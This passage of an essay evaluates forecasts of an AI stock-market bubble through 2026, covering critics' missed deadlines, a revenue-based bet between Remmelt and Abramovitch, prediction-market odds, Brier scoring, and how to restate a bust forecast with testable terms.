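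Zitron's later forecasts changed both the date and the target. *AI Bubble 2027*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues that Nvidia's growth must eventually slow and that "the AI story crumbles with it". He told Ars Technica that there were now two or three bubbles, including computing firms such as CoreWeave and the market's obsession with Nvidia (*Ars Live recap*). Counting more things as the bubble makes his forecast easier to fulfil.

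Optimists have been vague too. *Is AI a bubble?* (Henrikh, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia was saying only "lunatics" would question the returns on AI, and that in July he agreed that this time was different. Chip shares peaked that June and lost a fifth of their value in July, but Huang's statements can't be scored as forecasts because he gave no price or date.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
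|---|---|---|
| Zitron, as reported by Gerard, April 2024 | The boom has three more quarters | Wrong |
| Gerard, April 2024 | Money for about two more years | Wrong about the money; chip shares peaked soon after |
| Marcus, August 2024 | Collapse in days or weeks, likely by the end of 2024 | Wrong |
| Marcus's *WIRED* essay, August 2024 | Collapse in 2025 | Wrong |
| Investor Bill Gurley in Fortune, March 2026 | The bubble is "about to burst" | No deadline; chip shares peaked three months later |
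| Higgins's firm, February 2026 | The bubble bursts in 2027 | Open, though shares began to fall in 2026 |
| Redwood, November 2026 | S&P 500 ends 2027 about 17% below its peak | Open |

### A bet with exact terms

In April 2025 a critic of AI companies who writes as Remmelt posted *If there turns out not to be an AI crash* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He offered to bet on a crash at odds of 1 to 7 and to pay $3,125 if none came. He struggled to define a crash, and wondered whether it should mean a 40% drop in venture investment in AI startups, a 30% drop in chatbot subscriptions, or data centre firms that couldn't pay their debts.

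Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, took him up on it, and they settled on different terms. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant at least two of these:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
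- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue in any quarter up to the end of 2026 is below $8.5 billion.

Remmelt would break even on average if the chance of a crash was one in six. He put the chance at about a quarter, which gave him an expected profit of $2,500. Abramovitch put it at about 4%, which gave him an expected profit of $3,800. Within days Remmelt lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet.

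The terms of the bet didn't match what Remmelt believed. He expected a crash by 2029 and thought investment would fall while customers mostly kept paying, but the bet ended in 2026 and measured only revenue. He had wanted to use investment figures, but Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates or tariffs. Remmelt also worried that Anthropic would avoid selling shares at a lower price for as long as it could, much as homeowners hold out in a bad market.

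By early 2026 Remmelt could no longer win. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the thresholds for 2025, and almost certainly for 2026. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about eight times its threshold. Abramovitch asked for his money and offered a similar new bet, saying he saw no reason to expect a crash. Chip shares later lost more than a third of their value, even as Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $89 billion in a quarter. Abramovitch could easily have lost if the bet had been about share prices instead of revenue.

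### Odds from prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents means roughly a 10% chance. Polymarket, where traders use real money, has a contract on the AI bubble bursting. According to Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, it pays out if at least three events from a list happen within 90 days. The list includes Nvidia closing 50% below its record, a fund of chip shares closing 40% below its record, OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy, another company buying OpenAI, and the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip falling to $1 an hour for five days. Henrikh also lists a 50% fall in the shares of a major supplier such as TSMC or Broadcom.

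Earlier contracts on an AI downturn by the end of 2025 and by March 2026 finished at zero, as Accrue's *AI industry downturn by December 31 2025* shows. Orrery's *The market moved* put the chance of a downturn by the end of 2026 at 22% in late July, after a one-day jump of 5.4 percentage points. The chance was 12% in August, according to *AI bubble burst by*, and 10% on 23 September, according to Henrikh. On 10 October, four days after Nvidia and the S&P 500 peaked, it was 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), which described anyone waiting for a year-end fall as "betting against the crowd".

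Some of that decline occurred because less time remained. If the daily risk had stayed at its late-July level, the chance would have dropped from 22% to about 12% by 10 October. Traders had cut it to about 6%, so they had become more confident just as the autumn fall began.

Still, 6% may have been a reasonable estimate for this contract. In late November Nvidia was 48% below its record, and another 4% drop would have met the contract's condition for the stock. At the end of the month, chip shares as a whole needed to fall about another 7% to meet theirs. Those were only two of the three events the contract required, so AI shareholders could lose half their money without it paying anything.

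Henrikh makes this point well, but he reads too much into the price for a later date. On 23 September, traders gave a 21% chance of a burst by the end of June 2027. He took the higher number to mean that they expected a burst later, but a burst is always more likely over a longer period. If the chance was 10% by New Year and 21% by the end of June, the chance in the first half of 2027, given no burst before then, was about 12%. That is roughly 2% a month, compared with 3% a month for the rest of 2026.

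Odds of a burst were higher under looser rules. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, where people bet play money, required either a sustained 20% fall in seven large technology companies or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 that the financial press blamed on an AI bubble. Its odds were 45% in December 2025 and 25% by March 2026. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was already 11% below its record on 5 November, according to Baystreet.ca's *How Much Further Does the AI Bubble Have to Pop?*, and share prices fell further over the next two weeks. That autumn's fall could therefore count as a burst on Manifold but not on Polymarket.

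Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* was at 39% in April 2026. The result depends on whether at least three major news outlets use a phrase like "AI bubble burst" for a lasting downturn, so editors' choice of words could decide who wins. The creator of another Manifold contract, *Will the AI bubble pop by x date*, complained that such rules had made the odds impossible to interpret, and suggested counting a fall of 35% or more within a short time. In June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, where users don't bet, gave a 25% chance of a crash in the seven large companies before 2027, but only a 7.2% chance that Nvidia would close below $100 during the year. *Did the AI Bubble Just Pop?* (Xplisset, 2026) reports that Nvidia was trading at $129.01 an hour before the close on 20 November.

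Traders also bet on Nvidia's price each month. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, found that they had been right about its direction nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of contracts, then badly wrong in October. The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who always bets that a rising share will keep rising will usually be right but will miss the most important fall.

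### What a missed forecast proves

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If someone gives an 80% chance of a bust within nine months and none comes, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. A 50% forecast would score 0.25, and a 10% forecast would score 0.01. If the bust had come, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.04 and the 10% forecast 0.81.

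Zitron, Gerard and Marcus gave no probabilities, so their early forecasts have no exact score. Marcus's "likely" could have meant 60%, which would score 0.36, or 90%, which would score 0.81. In the bet between Remmelt and Abramovitch, Remmelt's original 25% scores 0.0625 and Abramovitch's 4% scores 0.0016. Abramovitch did better, but one result isn't enough to tell how much of that was skill.

A long period without a bust can be weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a bust is 10% each quarter, the chance of avoiding one for eight quarters is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. That rate is plausible, because about half of the US industries whose shares had doubled crashed within two years, or roughly 9% a quarter. The two calm years after Gerard's forecast could easily have happened even if the danger was real throughout.

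Eight quiet quarters are still some evidence against the sceptics. They had an 85% chance of happening if the true risk of a bust was 2% a quarter, about twice the chance if the risk was 10%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

Forecasts with short deadlines have fared much worse. An 80% chance of a bust within nine months means about a 42% chance each quarter, and at that rate eight quarters in a row would pass without a bust only about 1.4% of the time. Anyone who kept renewing such a forecast for two years should have become much less sure of it.

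The same reasoning limits how much credit the pessimists would deserve if the 2026 fall became a bust. If the chance of a bust is 10% each quarter, the chance of at least one in 11 quarters, roughly the time from spring 2024 to the end of 2026, is 69%. Someone who predicted a bust every quarter would probably have been right in that time. Luu also points out that a forecaster can be right for bad reasons or wrong despite good ones.

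### Do the failed crypto forecasts count against AI ones?

Economists such as Redwood based their AI forecasts on revenue and capital spending. Tether's survival is irrelevant to both, so the failed crypto forecasts can count against only the people who made them.

Gerard and Castor did make such forecasts, and their record is a good reason to ignore their dates, but not a reason to expect AI shares to do well. If a critic predicts a crash every January whatever is happening, the prediction contains no information, and an investor should go back to the base rate of crashes. That rate is about one in two over two years for an industry that has risen as fast as chipmakers did. A critic's forecasts would be evidence against a crash only if crashes were rarer in the years when he predicted one.

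Gerard underestimated how long the money would last for both Tether and AI. That suggests giving his forecasts a later date and a lower probability. Whether his complaints about AI products and promoters are right depends on evidence about AI.

### Applying the lessons of crypto

Tether's critics were right that it had lied about its reserves but wrong that it would soon collapse. In 2024 Zitron similarly took AI companies' heavy losses as a sign of a bubble. The losses may have been a sign of one, but OpenAI lost more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was still raising money. A company's losses show how much money it needs from investors, but anyone forecasting its collapse also has to explain why investors will refuse to provide it.

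A forecast of an AI bust should name who will have to sell or stop paying, and when. Anchor's depositors could leave at any moment and its subsidy was running out at a known rate, so an outsider could estimate how long it had. Nvidia has no depositors, but CoreWeave has to borrow every few months and OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. A forecaster can give a date for when either company will next need money.

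Critics of crypto also overlooked possible sources of support. Higher interest rates made Tether profitable, new funds bought bitcoin, and the US government guaranteed the deposits that Circle held at a failed bank. For AI, Where's Your Ed At cites the venture capitalist Jon Sakoda, who calculated that venture firms would run out of money in six quarters if they kept investing at the same pace. His calculation leaves out other sources of funding. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion from its stock market listing, and chipmakers and cloud companies have been guaranteeing their customers' debts. A government rescue is also possible, though a forecaster should give it a probability rather than assume it.

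People tend to overestimate the chance that a long chain of events will happen. In 2021 the full case against bitcoin required Tether to fail, bitcoin to crash as a result, and the price never to recover. If someone had given those steps chances of 60%, 70% and 40%, each assuming that the previous step had happened, the chance of all three would have been only about 17%. People can also underestimate the chance of a bust that has several possible causes. With three independent causes that each had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one would be 43%. AI's weak points aren't independent, since a failure at OpenAI would hurt CoreWeave and Oracle, so the combined chance would be lower than 43%.

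Anyone who forecasts a lasting collapse has to define what would count as a recovery. Bitcoin's critics looked right in November 2022 but wrong in October 2025. Chip shares fell by a fifth in July 2026 and regained much of the loss by the end of September, so someone who had predicted only "a crash" could have claimed success in August and looked wrong a month later.

### One forecast, rewritten

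Zitron claims that the AI story will crumble once Nvidia's growth slows. A slowdown is almost certain. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that Henrikh cites, up 106% from a year earlier, and if it kept doubling every year, it would pass $380 billion a quarter within two years. The effect of a slowdown on share prices is much less clear.

Nvidia's biggest customers are the hyperscalers, so the forecast can start with them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they cut their combined capital spending in 2027. If they do, suppose there is a 60% chance that the chip index falls to 60% below its record, and if they don't, a 15% chance. The total is

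0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.285

Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that such a fall lasts, which leaves room for new buyers or a government rescue. Multiplying by 0.7 gives about 20%. All these inputs are illustrative guesses, but anyone who disagrees can replace them. The forecast now reads:

> There is a 20% chance that the PHLX Semiconductor Index will close at least 60% below its June 2026 record by 31 December 2027, and will still be at least 50% below that record one year after it first does so.

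The index would have to fall another 38% from its level at the end of November 2026 to meet the first condition. If it fell by half and then recovered, the forecast event wouldn't count as having happened, even if AI shares had been overpriced. The failure of a large AI company and a drop in new funding would need separate forecasts, because share prices can crash without either.

A rewritten forecast like this is less exciting than "the bubble is about to burst", but its author can lose.

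### Right too late

Betting on a good forecast can still lose money. Nvidia traded at about $90 a share when Zitron first called AI a bubble. Someone who shorted the stock then would still have been down about $60 a share at the end of November 2026. At the October record, the loss would have been about $150 a share, more than the original sale price. Long before that, the lender would have demanded more collateral and closed the position if the short seller didn't provide it.

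Put options pay out if a share falls below a set price before a set date. They limit the buyer's loss to what they cost, but they expire. Suppose a bettor has $12,000 and spends $2,000 each quarter on options that pay only if there is a bust that quarter. If the chance of a bust is 10% a quarter, there is a 53% chance that the money runs out before one comes. Spending $600 a quarter would make the money last five years and cut that chance to 12%, but a winning bet would pay less than a third as much.
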